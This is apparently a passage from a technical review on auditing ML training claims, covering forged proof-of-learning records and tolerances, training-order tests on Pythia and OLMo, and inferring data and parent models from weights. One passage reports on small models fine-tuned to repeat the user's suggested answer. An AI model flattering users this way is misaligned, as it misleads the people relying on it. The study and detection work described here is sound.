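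Suliman and colleagues agree that zero error is achievable under these conditions, and think it may be necessary where the stakes are high, as in medicine. Their practical objection is that an examiner often won't have the original hardware, and without it some error is usually unavoidable.

For LeNet, no single tolerance passes honest records from both an RTX 4090 and a Tesla V100 and also fails every record that contains a false example. If an examiner tests the model on an RTX 4090, finds a reproduction error of 10⁻⁸ and uses that as the tolerance, an honest developer who trained on a V100 will fail, because the error between the two chips is 10⁻⁷ or, without auto-tuning, 10⁻⁶. Raising the tolerance to 10⁻⁶ lets the honest record pass, but also some records in which one example in a large batch is false.

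Baluta also argues against small tolerances because of how errors grow. Baluta took five pairs of LeNet weights that differed only by a rounding error of a few times 10⁻¹⁴ and continued training both members of each pair on identical batches. The largest difference in any weight was between 0.0003 and 0.002 after one epoch, or about 1,000 steps, and between 0.003 and 0.006 after five. The weights also drifted apart when Baluta substituted one batch and then continued with the true data. In VGGmini, the gap shrank at first and took about 8,000 steps to exceed its original size.

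This shows that a nearly matching batch leads to a different final model if training continues from it. But it doesn't help an examiner using different hardware, because rounding errors in honest training grow in the same way, so a large difference after a few thousand steps would not be evidence of fraud. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues similarly report in *Proof-of-Learning* that the error is close to zero for a single step but that randomness builds up with the number of steps. Restarting from the recorded checkpoint at every step prevents this build-up, but it also prevents a forger's errors from building up.

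The disagreement is partly about what the examiner can demand. If the developer has to name the chip and software, and the examiner can get the same ones, Baluta's standard is reasonable and much safer. Otherwise, the examiner has to measure the reproduction error for the particular model, number format and pair of chips, as Suliman and colleagues did, and set the tolerance just above it. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* aims to make training give identical bits on different chips, which would remove the need to choose between these approaches.

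### Could another batch match exactly?

Even an examiner with zero tolerance would accept a false batch that gave exactly the same update as the true one. Baluta's thesis and *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) present the same method for ruling this out for a particular checkpoint and dataset. The method assumes fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of binary digits after the point. Their sums don't depend on the order of addition, so an exact match is well defined.

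The method relies on odd and even numbers. Suppose that a dataset has three examples with these gradients, in multiples of the smallest number that the format can represent:

g₁ = (4, 8, 15), g₂ = (−8, 5, 8), g₃ = (1, 8, 4)

If two different batches of the same size had the same total gradient, subtracting one total from the other would give zero. Gradients in both batches would cancel, and each of the rest would have a plus or minus sign. But only g₁ has an odd third entry, so any combination that includes g₁ also has an odd third entry and can't be zero. The same argument excludes g₂ because of its second entry and g₃ because of its first. No gradients are left to form the difference, so two different batches of the same size can't have the same total.

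For larger datasets, a computer can use standard linear algebra to search for a combination in which every entry is even. If there is none, no other batch from the dataset can match. If there is one, the check is inconclusive, because an even number needn't be zero.

Baluta applied the check to 55 checkpoints from three image classifiers, including LeNet and VGGmini, each time with 25,600 examples as possible substitutes. The check ruled out an exact match at all 55, taking about 23 seconds per checkpoint for LeNet and 2.7 hours for VGGmini. Thudi and colleagues had called the same kind of record forgeable because they accepted approximate matches.

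The result of the check also depends on numerical precision. For five LeNet checkpoints, the check always succeeded with 21 or more binary digits after the point and never with 13 or fewer. Baluta trained the networks with ordinary floating-point numbers and converted the gradients afterwards, so the proof applies to a rounded version of the run. The proof covers only substitutes from the given dataset, so it doesn't rule out a match with data from elsewhere.

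Suliman and colleagues considered substitutes from anywhere. They showed that no two single examples share a gradient in a fully connected classifier, assuming "one-hot" labels, meaning 1 for the right class and 0 for all the others. The result holds because an example can be calculated from its gradient. Each neuron in the first layer has one weight per input and a bias, a constant that it adds to the weighted sum of the inputs. The gradient for a weight equals the gradient for the bias times the input. If the bias has a gradient of 0.2 and the two weights have gradients of 0.6 and 1.0, the inputs must have been 3 and 5. The gradients in the last layer then determine the label. This works unless the gradients in the first layer are all zero.

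Averaging over a batch hides the individual inputs, so a large enough batch can have exact substitutes, or twins. Suliman and colleagues constructed a twin for a batch of 32 MNIST digits and a network with eight hidden neurons. The error was about 10⁻⁷, which is within the range of rounding error in an honest training run. But a twin's pixels can take any value, so an examiner should also check that the recorded data are valid images.

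They also searched for valid twins by brute force, using logistic regression and a network with ten hidden neurons. The images had only four pixels with two to six possible shades, and there were three classes and up to five images per batch. In the 14 set-ups that were small enough, they compared one random batch with every other possible batch, up to 7.6 million of them, and never found a match. This is limited evidence that valid twins don't exist, because in ten of the 14 set-ups their theorem doesn't guarantee even real-valued twins. It doesn't cover the network with batches this small, and for logistic regression with three classes it normally covers only batches of at least three. Their conjecture that finding valid twins is infeasible remains unproved.

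### How rare are near-matches?

An examiner with a tolerance above zero also has to consider examples that match only approximately. Dixit and colleagues give a general limit for smooth losses. The share of possible examples whose gradient lies within ε of a given one is at most proportional to

ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of values in an example. The number r counts the independent directions in which an example can change while its gradient barely moves. If a classifier ignores most of the pixels in an image, r is close to d, and the limit is weak. In linear regression r is only 2, so near-matches quickly become rare as the tolerance shrinks.

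The constant in front of this expression grows quickly with d, so for a fixed tolerance and large enough examples, the limit rises above 100% and excludes nothing. The limit also depends on how strongly the gradient responds to changes in the example and how fast that response varies. If we set both quantities to 1 and r to 0, its most favourable value, the limit for a 784-pixel image is below 100% only when ε is less than about 7.6 × 10⁻⁵. At a learning rate of 0.01, the weights must then be within about 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ of each other, which is in the range of LeNet's reproduction errors between chips. The real values could easily be less favourable.

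Dixit and colleagues conclude that a forger would need highly unusual data, which an examiner could detect with statistical tests on the recorded batches. This may be true of very close matches to a single example. But the substitutes in the earlier forging experiments were ordinary images from the same dataset. A test for unusual data would probably have missed them, but recomputing the training step exposes them.

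The bounds also apply to one step at a time, limiting how many examples would fit, given a recorded checkpoint. Removing an example from a whole record is harder for a developer than the bounds suggest, because each appearance of the example needs its own close match.

### What changes with language models

The review transformer is the closest to a language model of the models in these experiments. Pythia-160M, which is tiny by current standards, has more than 240 times as many weights. Size alone may not matter much, since Suliman and colleagues found no link between the number of weights and the reproduction error in 32-bit training. In float16, the error increased with model size, but the four models also differ in design and data.

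Other differences favour the forger. Developers commonly train language models in bfloat16, the format in which honest and false steps were hardest to tell apart. The batches are also large, so one false sequence in a Pythia batch would be one of 1,024. And a language model may see a document only once or a few times, so the developer might have to alter only one step. If the examiner recomputes only 1% of the steps, chosen at random, a single altered step has a 99% chance of escaping notice, however large its mismatch.

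But text should also help the examiner, because the tokens in a batch determine which rows of the token table change, as in the fingerprints of Tang and colleagues. A substitute for a document with rare names would need the same rare names, or the wrong rows would change. Adam might make such a mismatch easier to see, because it scales each weight's update by the typical size of its past gradients, so even a small gradient can move a weight that rarely changes. It could magnify some rounding errors in the same way, though. The experiments of Suliman and colleagues and of Baluta used plain stochastic gradient descent, so they don't show whether Adam would widen the gap between honest and false records.

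Baluta's check for exact matches would be hard to use at this scale. It can succeed only if the model has at least as many weights as the dataset has examples. Baluta notes that the language model T5-base doesn't meet this condition, since it has about 220 million weights and about 365 million training records. Pythia-160M narrowly meets it, with 160 million weights and about 146 million training sequences. But by Baluta's worst-case formula, checking one checkpoint against all those sequences would take about 3 × 10²⁴ operations on single bits. Even at 64 bits per operation, the check would take over 100 times as many operations as the entire training run.

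An examiner who recomputed the right steps would therefore probably notice if a developer had replaced whole batches of a language model's training data. The experiments with small networks give much less reason to expect the examiner to notice a single replaced document, especially if the examiner has different chips and the developer trained in bfloat16.

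## Do the weights keep a trace of the order of training?

Tang and colleagues could check the order of the data only because they had very early checkpoints. A fainter trace lasts until the end of training. Language models tend to predict text they saw late in training slightly better than text they saw early. This difference is far smaller than the normal variation in predictability between passages, but across a million passages it can be enough to test a claimed order.

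A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The log-likelihood of a passage is the sum of the log probabilities the model gave to the tokens that did come next, so it is higher when the model predicts the passage well. The usual loss for language models is the negative log-likelihood averaged over the tokens.

### How the trace fades

*The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jing Huang, a colleague of Potts, inserted a passage once into the continued training of OLMo 2 7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights. The loss on the passage fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 over the next 25 updates, then rose and stayed between 2.50 and 2.55 until the experiment ended, 200 updates after the insertion. Without the insertion, the loss stayed near 2.75. Earlier work by Huang and others attributes the delay before the lowest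 point to the Adam optimizer's running averages of past gradients.

Later batches gradually erase the trace, so older examples should have fainter traces. Potts also shows a plot by Huang, Rohith Kuditipudi and Sally Zhu of the average loss on five groups of training examples, from around updates 5,000, 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of one run. At every checkpoint, among the groups the model had already seen, the loss was lowest on the most recent group and higher on each earlier one. Five groups have 120 possible orders, so a single checkpoint would show all five in the right order by chance less than 1% of the time. A model that had seen the data in a different order did not show this pattern.

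The 2023 paper that introduced the Pythia models had reported the opposite, that memorised passages were spread evenly over the run. Potts thinks the paper's strict criterion probably hid the effect, because it counted only passages the model could reproduce word for word and so would miss a slight rise in probability.

How well a model remembers an example depends on more than recency. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, cites evidence that models absorb new text most readily 10% to 20% of the way through training. The trace therefore may not strengthen steadily from the first batch to the last. A test based on it requires only that the model remember later examples better on the whole.

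### Correlating likelihood with position

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test. A palimpsest is a parchment on which older writing shows faintly beneath the new. The test is meant for a developer who suspects that someone else's model is a modified copy of their own, and who knows the order in which their own run used its data. It can also check whether a model's weights are consistent with a claimed order.

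The examiner draws a random sample of training examples, notes each one's position in the claimed order, and runs them through the model to get their log-likelihoods. The examiner then ranks the examples twice, once by position and once by likelihood. The correlation between the two rankings, called Spearman's ρ, is 1 if they agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The p-value is the share of random reorderings of the positions that give a ρ at least as high.

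If d is the difference between an example's two ranks and there are no ties, then for n examples

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose that four examples in positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 have likelihood ranks 1, 3, 2 and 4. Position and rank differ by 1 for two examples and match for the other two, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Despite this high correlation, the p-value is 1/6, because 4 of the 24 possible orders give a ρ at least this high.

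With many examples, the examiner doesn't need to carry out the reorderings, because a formula converts ρ into a test statistic with a known distribution:

t = ρ·√((n − 2)/(1 − ρ²))

A correlation of ρ = 0.01 over a million examples gives a t of about 10, which an unrelated model would reach with probability about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. With only 10,000 examples, the same correlation gives t = 1, which about one unrelated model in six would reach. For a given correlation, t grows with the square root of the number of examples, so a correlation of 0.001 needs 100 million examples to reach t = 10.

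The examiner needs fewer examples if it allows for how predictable each text is. The one-weight model shows why. After training on the targets 1 and then 3, the weight is 1.75, and the loss is 0.28 on the first target and 0.78 on the second. Later examples usually have lower loss, but here the later one has the higher loss because 3 was further from the starting weight of 0. A second model, trained on 2 and 2, has a weight of 1.5 and losses of 0.125 and 1.125 on the targets 1 and 3. The first model therefore has a higher loss than the second on the early example and a lower loss on the late one, as expected from its training order. If it had trained on 3 and then 1, the comparison would have been reversed.

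Kuditipudi and colleagues make this correction by subtracting the log-likelihoods of a reference model that had no connection with the claimed order. They tested Pythia-6.9B-deduped, a larger model in the same family as Pythia-160M, on 20 million tokens. Without a reference model, the p-value was 0.21, which is not significant evidence of a trace. With Llama 3 8B as the reference, it was 0.008, and with a Pythia model of the same size that had trained on similar data in another order, it was 8 × 10⁻²⁰. An examiner rarely has a reference model so similar to the one being tested.

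### Why the data have to be shuffled

The p-value is valid only if the data was shuffled, which developers normally do before training. If a model is unrelated to the run, its likelihoods can't depend on how the shuffle came out. The claimed order was then as likely as any other, so its rank among the random reorderings is random. An examiner who accepts p-values of up to 1% as proof of a connection will therefore wrongly link 1% of unrelated models to the run.

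This holds whatever the data contain and however the unrelated model works. Even if that model was trained on the same texts, and so predicts all of them well, there is no reason to expect it to predict the later ones better. Many other statistical tests on models need a set of comparable texts that the developer didn't use, and can give wrong results if those texts differ from the training data in some other way. The order test doesn't need such a set because it compares the training examples with each other.

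The guarantee fails if the order was not random. Suppose a developer trains on encyclopedia articles first and computer code second. Most models find code easier to predict than prose, so even an unrelated model would show a correlation with this order. If the data was shuffled within each stage of training, the examiner can still run the test within a stage. The claimed order must also be independent of the model under test. If someone could have drawn it up after seeing the model's likelihoods, the p-value is invalid. This is a reason to fix training records in advance.

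### Results on released models

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested Pythia and OLMo, two model families that are unusual because the order of their training data is public. For base models with about 7 billion parameters, the correlations were between 0.001 and 0.1, large enough to give extremely small p-values with up to a million passages of 64 tokens each. As a check, they tested six models that had not trained in either of the two Pythia orders, including Llama 3 8B and four OLMo models, and all the p-values were above 0.1.

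Kuditipudi and colleagues then tested 41 models derived from Pythia and OLMo by the original developers or others. Most had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on new data, and a few were averages of several fine-tuned models. They report p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six, but their detailed results show seven above that level, four from Pythia and three from OLMo. The three from OLMo still had p-values between about 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵. Two of these came from a family for which the order of the second epoch wasn't available, so the test had to rely on the order of the first, which leaves a fainter trace.

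The four Pythia exceptions all had 1.4 billion weights, the second-smallest size among the derivatives. One had a p-value of 5 × 10⁻⁶. The other three showed no convincing sign of their origin, with p-values from 0.03 to 0.64, but fine-tuning had damaged them badly. Their loss on the original training data had risen from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6, so the probability they typically gave the right token was about 4 to 13 times lower than before.

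Larger models keep a stronger trace. Lambda Labs had fine-tuned Pythia models of three sizes, apparently on the same set of instructions, judging by the models' names. The p-value was 0.03 for the model with 1.4 billion weights, 2 × 10⁻¹² for the one with 6.9 billion and 6 × 10⁻³⁶ for the one with 12 billion. The trace was also stronger in the first few tokens of each training sequence than in later tokens.

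A second pass through the data in a new order doesn't remove the trace of the first. OLMo 7B trained on another 544 billion tokens after its first epoch, and a test for the first epoch's order still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰, using 64 million tokens of examples. For OLMo 1.7, which trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, the p-value was below 10⁻⁴, and that took 256 million tokens of examples. Kuditipudi and colleagues also trained a tiny model for ten epochs on 50,000 simple children's stories, reshuffled each time. The final model usually showed a correlation with the order of each of the last four or five epochs. Only some of the earlier epochs left a detectable trace.

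An examiner who can only send prompts to a model can also run the test, even if the model returns text without probabilities. Repeated sampling gives a rough estimate of each probability, which is good enough for ranking. With three million prompts for OLMo 7B and one sampled token for each, the p-value was 1.6 × 10⁻⁴.

Text is much harder to test when the examiner can't choose the prompts. One method counts how many phrases the text shares with each batch of training data and correlates the counts with the order of the batches. For text from a Pythia checkpoint at update 100,000, this method needed over a million tokens to get a typical p-value below 0.05. When the text came from the final model, 43,000 updates later, even 19 million tokens gave no evidence of the earlier batches' order. Another method repeats the last part of the training run several times with reshuffled data, then checks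 whether the text is more likely under the original model than under the new ones. In tiny models, 320 tokens were enough, but the method lost its power after fine-tuning on as little as 1% of the original amount of data.

### A Pythia model with the wrong label

The test also turned up a mistake in the documentation of a widely used model. EleutherAI, the group behind Pythia, released most sizes in two versions. One had trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text, and the other, marked "deduped", on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. Each dataset has its own published order. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested the models against both orders, with these p-values:

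| Model | Order of the standard Pile | Order of the deduplicated Pile |
|---|---|---|
| pythia-1.4b | 9.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.15 |
| pythia-1.4b-deduped | 0.96 | 5.4 × 10⁻²³ |
| pythia-2.8b-deduped | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.91 |
| pythia-2.8b-deduped-v0 | 0.73 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷⁹ |
| pythia-12b-deduped | 0.93 | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵⁸ |

Only pythia-2.8b-deduped matches the wrong order, although its earlier "v0" release matches the right one. Researchers often use this model to study how training proceeds, and some have presumably compared it with its standard counterpart to measure the effect of removing duplicates.

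*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, a follow-up on a personal website, approached the question by retraining. It trained the published checkpoint of the untrained model for a while on the standard Pile and, separately, on the deduplicated Pile, then measured the distance from each result to the corresponding published checkpoint of pythia-2.8b-deduped. With 16 processors, the distance was 2.36 for the standard Pile and 2.63 for the deduplicated one. The standard Pile also came closer in every other set-up that tested both datasets. For a much smaller model, pythia-70m-deduped, the deduplicated Pile came closer, as expected.

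The author calls this evidence "convincing but not conclusive", and one control run supports that caution. After 128 updates of the small model, the standard Pile gave a distance of 5.06, and deduplicated data prepared and shuffled by a different procedure gave 5.14. The right dataset in the wrong order can therefore give as large a distance as the wrong dataset. The p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰ is much stronger evidence than the distances, though the retraining is useful because it doesn't depend on memorisation.

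The standard pythia-2.8b would be the natural model for comparison, but its files are faulty. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), a study of how representations develop during training, fingerprinted every checkpoint file before using it and found that files in the standard model's repository were exact copies of the deduped model's files from the same steps. Kuditipudi and colleagues had reported a p-value of 5.1 × 10⁻⁶² for the standard model on the standard order, almost the same as for pythia-2.8b-deduped, but they were probably testing nearly the same weights twice.

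The order test therefore identified the data used to train these weights, but it can't establish how the mistake happened. EleutherAI may have trained the deduped model on the wrong dataset or released a correctly trained standard model under the wrong name, and either mistake would produce the same file.

### Recency inside the network

The order of training also affects a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing an input. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people. They replaced each name with a made-up one so that the model couldn't draw on what it already knew. They split the people into six groups and trained on one group after another, for five epochs each.

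After the last training stage, the researchers asked the model a kind of question it had not seen in fine-tuning, such as what a given name means, and recorded its activations. In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the average activations for the six groups lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training. Four separate fine-tuning runs with different data gave roughly parallel lines.

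To see whether this worked for individual names, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that take the activations as input. They trained a probe on 80% of the names to tell first-stage names from last-stage names, then tested it on the rest. It was right more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neighbouring stages were harder to separate, especially the early ones. When the model had trained on all six groups mixed together from the start, the probes did no better than guessing.

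The difference persists through further training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model for another 30 epochs on all six groups mixed together, so nothing in the training favored keeping them separate. Probes could still distinguish the first group from the last about 63% of the time. Their accuracy fell mostly in the first few epochs and then stayed almost level. Activation size and the model's confidence in its answers explained only a small part of the effect.

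The activations depend on later and longer training as well as on when the model first saw a group. When the model trained on one of the old groups again as a seventh stage, that group moved to the "recent" end of the line. Sometimes other groups moved with it and their order reversed, as happened after stage 2 was repeated. Training on a group for 15 epochs instead of 5 also moved it further towards the recent end. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect that a long stage followed by a very short one would appear in the wrong order. An outsider who found a group at the recent end therefore couldn't tell whether the model had seen it last or had just seen it more often.

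The signal was also much weaker for individual training examples than for people. In another experiment, every person appeared in both training stages, but with different questions in each. Probes identified a particular question's stage only about 60% of the time, and after mixed training they could no longer do so. This is compatible with the traces that Kuditipudi and colleagues found after later epochs, because a correlation of 0.01 can't be detected in a few thousand examples and becomes clear only in hundreds of thousands.

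### Testing an order and recovering one

Even when the test gives a tiny p-value, the order of any two training examples is hard to tell from the weights. If an examiner guesses that the example with the higher likelihood came later, a correlation of 0.01 makes the guess right only about 50.3% of the time. A correlation of 0.1, the top of the range that Kuditipudi and colleagues found, raises this to only about 53%. The test works because it adds up a million such weak indications, but someone must supply the order in which to add them.

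By a rough calculation that assumes normal distributions, a correlation of 0.01 over a million examples supplies about 72 bits of information about their order. That is plenty to pick the true order out of a short list of candidates, as with the two Pythia datasets, but specifying one order of a million examples takes about 18.5 million bits. The weights may contain other traces that hold more information, but nobody has recovered the full order of a training run from them.

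A claimed order can pass the test even if part of it is wrong. If half of the positions in a record are correct and the other half are random, the correlation falls by about half. In the example with ρ = 0.01, t would drop from 10 to 5, which an unrelated model would still reach only about three times in ten million. A pass shows that the claimed order is related to the real one, but it gives very little evidence about any particular batch. The test therefore complements recomputing recorded steps but can't replace it.

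A failed test is harder to interpret than a passed one, because small models and heavily fine-tuned ones can fail even when the claimed order is correct. The results for pythia-2.8b-deduped were persuasive because the same weights failed with one order and passed with another. Lineage tests that compare weights directly require a suspected parent's weights but not the training order.

The order test also requires a developer to disclose training data, which many are unwilling to do. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of the order, such as the relative positions of the Wikipedia articles. A random part of a shuffled order is still shuffled, so the p-value remains valid, but the smaller sample makes the test less sensitive.

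Recovering a coarse order may be more realistic than recovering a full one. In the plot by Huang, Kuditipudi and Zhu, the average losses alone would have put the five groups in the right order, although someone had to know which examples belonged together. Activations may also help recover the order. In the six-stage experiment, the direction that separated stage 5 from stage 6 also put the four earlier stages in the right order. An outsider could therefore fine-tune an open-weight model on two new groups of facts, find the direction that separates them and see where older facts lie along it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest trying this on pretraining data but have not done so. Shuffled pretraining would be harder than their six separate stages, because texts about a well-known person are usually scattered over the whole run, so the activations may not reflect a single date.

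## What else can be inferred from the weights about the data and the parent model?

Someone has to propose a training order before it can be tested. An outsider may also want to know what kinds of data a developer used and in what proportions, which examples the data included, and which earlier model (the parent) provided the starting weights. Researchers have tried to infer all of these from the weights and have had the most success with the parent model.

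### The kind of data

The most direct approach is to give the weights to a capable language model and ask what the network learned from. Takehi and colleagues (2026) tried this by giving the weights of some small networks to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, using grading rules written in advance and mostly new networks.

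Three of the networks were language models that predict one character at a time. Kundu trained one on Python code, one on Japanese written in Latin letters and one on English Wikipedia articles, then removed the parts that link numbers to characters. This left about 7.1 million weights per model. Claude could do any calculation on those weights but could not run the network. Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs, with 30% to 40% confidence, so it was right only in the five runs on the English model. Kundu reports that GPT-6 Astra named the right language in all six attempts in the original study.

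The two studies used different networks and included few attempts, so they don't establish how often this works. But Claude failed even though there was useful evidence in the weights. It estimated that the Python model had an effective vocabulary of about 75 to 100 characters, and the other two 26 to 38. Someone who knew the three candidates could have used this difference to pick out the Python model. Claude explained the difference away, and it never considered romanised Japanese.

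Claude also fell back on a familiar answer with image generators trained on circles, squares or triangles, guessing handwritten digits in 11 of 21 runs. It did recognise all ten untrained networks in the study as untrained. It also did well in a test with only two possibilities, for which Kundu fine-tuned three pairs of small language models. One model in each pair learned to answer questions correctly and the other to repeat whatever answer the user suggested. Claude picked out the second kind from the weights in all six runs, whereas GPT-6 Astra had failed at a similar task in all four attempts. However, Claude made two runs on each pair and relied on the same evidence in both, so this is closer to three correct guesses than to six.

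### The proportions of the data

An examiner with a list of possible sources can try to estimate how much of the training data came from each. Suppose a developer trains the one-weight model on a mixture of 4s and 1s, with the whole dataset in every batch. If training continues long enough, the weight settles at the average of the data. A final weight of 3 then means two-thirds of the examples were 4s. But if the developer might also have used 3s, the same weight could have come from training on 3s alone. A real network has enough weights to distinguish many more sources, but its weights depend on the proportions in a far more complicated way.

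Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, present a method for models that someone has fine-tuned. The examiner needs the base model, which is the model before fine-tuning, and some sample texts from each possible source, or domain. The checkpoints between the base model and the fine-tuned one usually aren't public, so the method replaces them with points on a straight line:

w(a) = (1 − a)·w_base + a·w_fine

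Here a runs from 0 to 1, and Huang and colleagues use 15 evenly spaced values. At each point, they compute the gradient for every sample text and measure how strongly training on that text would push the weights towards the fine-tuned model:

score = −∇L(w(a), x) · v / |v|, where v = w_fine − w(a)

They then rescale the scores at each point and average them within each domain.

These averages aren't proportions yet. If five-sixths of the data for the one-weight model are 1s and the rest are 4s, training takes w from 0 to 1.5. Halfway along the line, at w = 0.75, a 4 scores 3.25 and a 1 scores 0.25, although there are five times as many 1s. The 4s score higher because they are further from w.

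One version of WARP converts the averages into proportions with a fixed formula. In a second version, the examiner fine-tunes the base model many times on mixtures with known proportions, then trains a small network to predict those proportions from the scores.

Huang and colleagues tested both versions on BERT and GPT-2, two early language models. They used four collections of short texts, such as news stories and reviews, and treated the three to ten categories in each collection as domains. For every collection they fine-tuned each model on 40 different mixtures of 5,000 texts. The table gives the average gap between the estimated and true share of a domain, so 0.046 means 4.6 percentage points:

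| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing random shares | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| Guessing equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Counting texts that the model seems to have trained on | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP, fixed formula | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP, learned conversion | 0.046 | 0.104 |

The third method is a form of membership inference, which judges one text at a time. It had a larger average error than WARP's learned version, but it did better in four of the eight combinations of model and text collection. On the ten-category collection, WARP's error on GPT-2 was 0.063, hardly better than the 0.069 from guessing equal shares.

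Surprisingly, WARP's learned version did worse with the real checkpoints from fine-tuning than with the straight line, and its error rose to 0.074 on BERT and 0.121 on GPT-2. Huang and colleagues think the real path is noisier, which makes the scores harder to interpret. If so, an outsider is at little disadvantage without the checkpoints.

The outsider needs the base model and the right list of domains. In these experiments, the outsider also had sample texts from the same collection as the training data, which is a considerable advantage. Huang and colleagues leave large language models, with dozens of domains and several stages of training, to future work. For pretraining, the "base model" would be the random starting weights, which developers rarely publish.

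### Other data that would do the same job

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, use similar gradient comparisons to search for actual texts. They too assume that the examiner has both the base model and the fine-tuned one. The examiner starts with a large public collection of texts and, if the model is a classifier, has the fine-tuned model label them. The examiner then computes each text's gradient at several points between the two models. To save computation, they use only the last layer's gradient and compress it.

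They then select texts one at a time so that the combined update points from the base model towards the fine-tuned one. Taking the texts with the highest individual scores works badly because many of them are nearly alike.

In their main experiment, Morris and colleagues tried to explain a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights, fine-tuned on 10,000 items from AG News, a set of news stories in four categories. They selected 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on them. The new model classified 80% of news stories correctly, compared with 65% when they used 1,000 random passages and 88% when they used the true data. The original fine-tuned model had labeled the random passages too, which helps explain why they did so much better than the 25% expected from guessing.

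The method fell further short of the true data on two other tasks. On DBPedia, which has 14 categories, accuracy was 60% with the selected passages, 40% with random ones and 88% with the true data. On IMDB film reviews, the figures were 64%, 55% and 81%.

These results are evidence of leakage, because passages chosen using the weights were much more useful than passages chosen at random. But they are also evidence that the training data can't be identified from what a model has learned. The developer trained on news stories, yet 1,000 encyclopedia passages, none of them in the training data, taught another model most of the same skill.

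The selected passages were only slightly more similar to the true training data than random ones were. Morris and colleagues compared numerical summaries of the texts' meaning and found a distance to the true data of 1.07 for the selected passages and 1.11 for random ones. When they gradually replaced selected texts with true training examples, the distance fell to 0.685.

This is a weaker kind of substitution than the one Thudi and colleagues studied, because Morris and colleagues compared the two models' accuracy, not their weights. Data that teach a similar skill may still produce quite different weights, so a more exact comparison of the weights might rule out some substitutes that pass an accuracy test.

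Morris and colleagues also mixed true training examples into the public collection. As the share of true examples grew, the selected texts performed better and more closely resembled the true data. The method might therefore help locate real training data in a collection that contains some, but it also returns useful texts when the collection contains none.

### Individual examples

Reconstruction methods try to calculate the training examples themselves. Once training has settled, the examples' gradients roughly cancel, since otherwise the weights would keep moving. The examiner therefore starts with random images and adjusts their pixels until their average gradient at the final weights is close to zero.

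In the one-weight model, this condition fixes only the average of the examples, but every further weight adds a condition. Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Data Reconstruction* that reconstruction is much more likely to succeed once a network has at least as many weights as there are unknown values in the data. A small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values, so a network would need about 1.5 million weights to match the number of values in 500 of them.

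Language models are usually far from this point. Pythia-160M, for example, trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per weight. Text poses another problem, as Morris and colleagues note, because these methods adjust the input in tiny steps. A pixel's brightness can be changed slightly, but a word can only be replaced with a different word.

Haim and colleagues recovered real training images from small classifiers in 2022. According to Runkel and colleagues, the method depended on small starting weights in the first layer, a network without biases, and training until the weights had settled. It could recover only the images closest to the dividing line between the classes. Buzaglo and colleagues extended the method in 2023 to more than two classes and to other loss functions.

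Even with enough weights, the conditions may not identify the training images. The gradient for every weight has the network's error on the image as a factor. If the network classifies an image correctly with near certainty, the error and the whole gradient are close to zero. That image then satisfies all the conditions, whether or not the developer trained on it.

Runkel and colleagues showed how much this matters. They trained two simple classifiers on CIFAR-10 photographs, then searched for images that would lead to the same weights if someone trained on them. They started the search in three different ways, and measured the squared distance between the original weights and those obtained from the reconstructed images:

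| Starting images | Reconstructed images | Distance, no hidden layer | Distance, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Noise | 0.0011 | 0.00006 |
| The true training images | The training images, or close likenesses | 0.0014 | 0.0017 |
| Other CIFAR-10 photographs | Those other photographs | 0.0030 | 0.0064 |

All the distances were small, and the noise matched the original weights more closely than the true images did, so a good match to the weights was not evidence that the search had found the training data. The search mostly returned the images it started from.

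The method of Buzaglo and colleagues had the same weakness. With carefully tuned starting noise, it produced some images that closely resembled training examples, but also plausible photographs with no close match in the training set. When Runkel and colleagues started it from photographs not used in training, most of the results again resembled the starting images, though it recovered one training image.

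The developer could check such reconstructions against the training set, but an outsider can't tell which ones are real. The networks were small, with at most three layers, so the ambiguity may be greater or smaller in larger ones. The ambiguity is also specific to this kind of search and doesn't apply in the same way to long passages that a language model repeats word for word.

### The parent model

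A model's lineage is easier to identify than its training data, because a large model starts with millions or billions of random weights. Two models that started separately would not share these starting weights by chance, and training doesn't erase them completely.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether two models started from separately drawn random weights. The test relies on the order of neurons within a hidden layer being arbitrary. Random starting weights favour no particular order, and standard training methods treat all the neurons in a layer alike, so any order of the trained neurons was equally likely. If two models are unrelated, the first neuron in one is therefore no more likely to resemble the first neuron in the other than to resemble any other neuron in the same layer.

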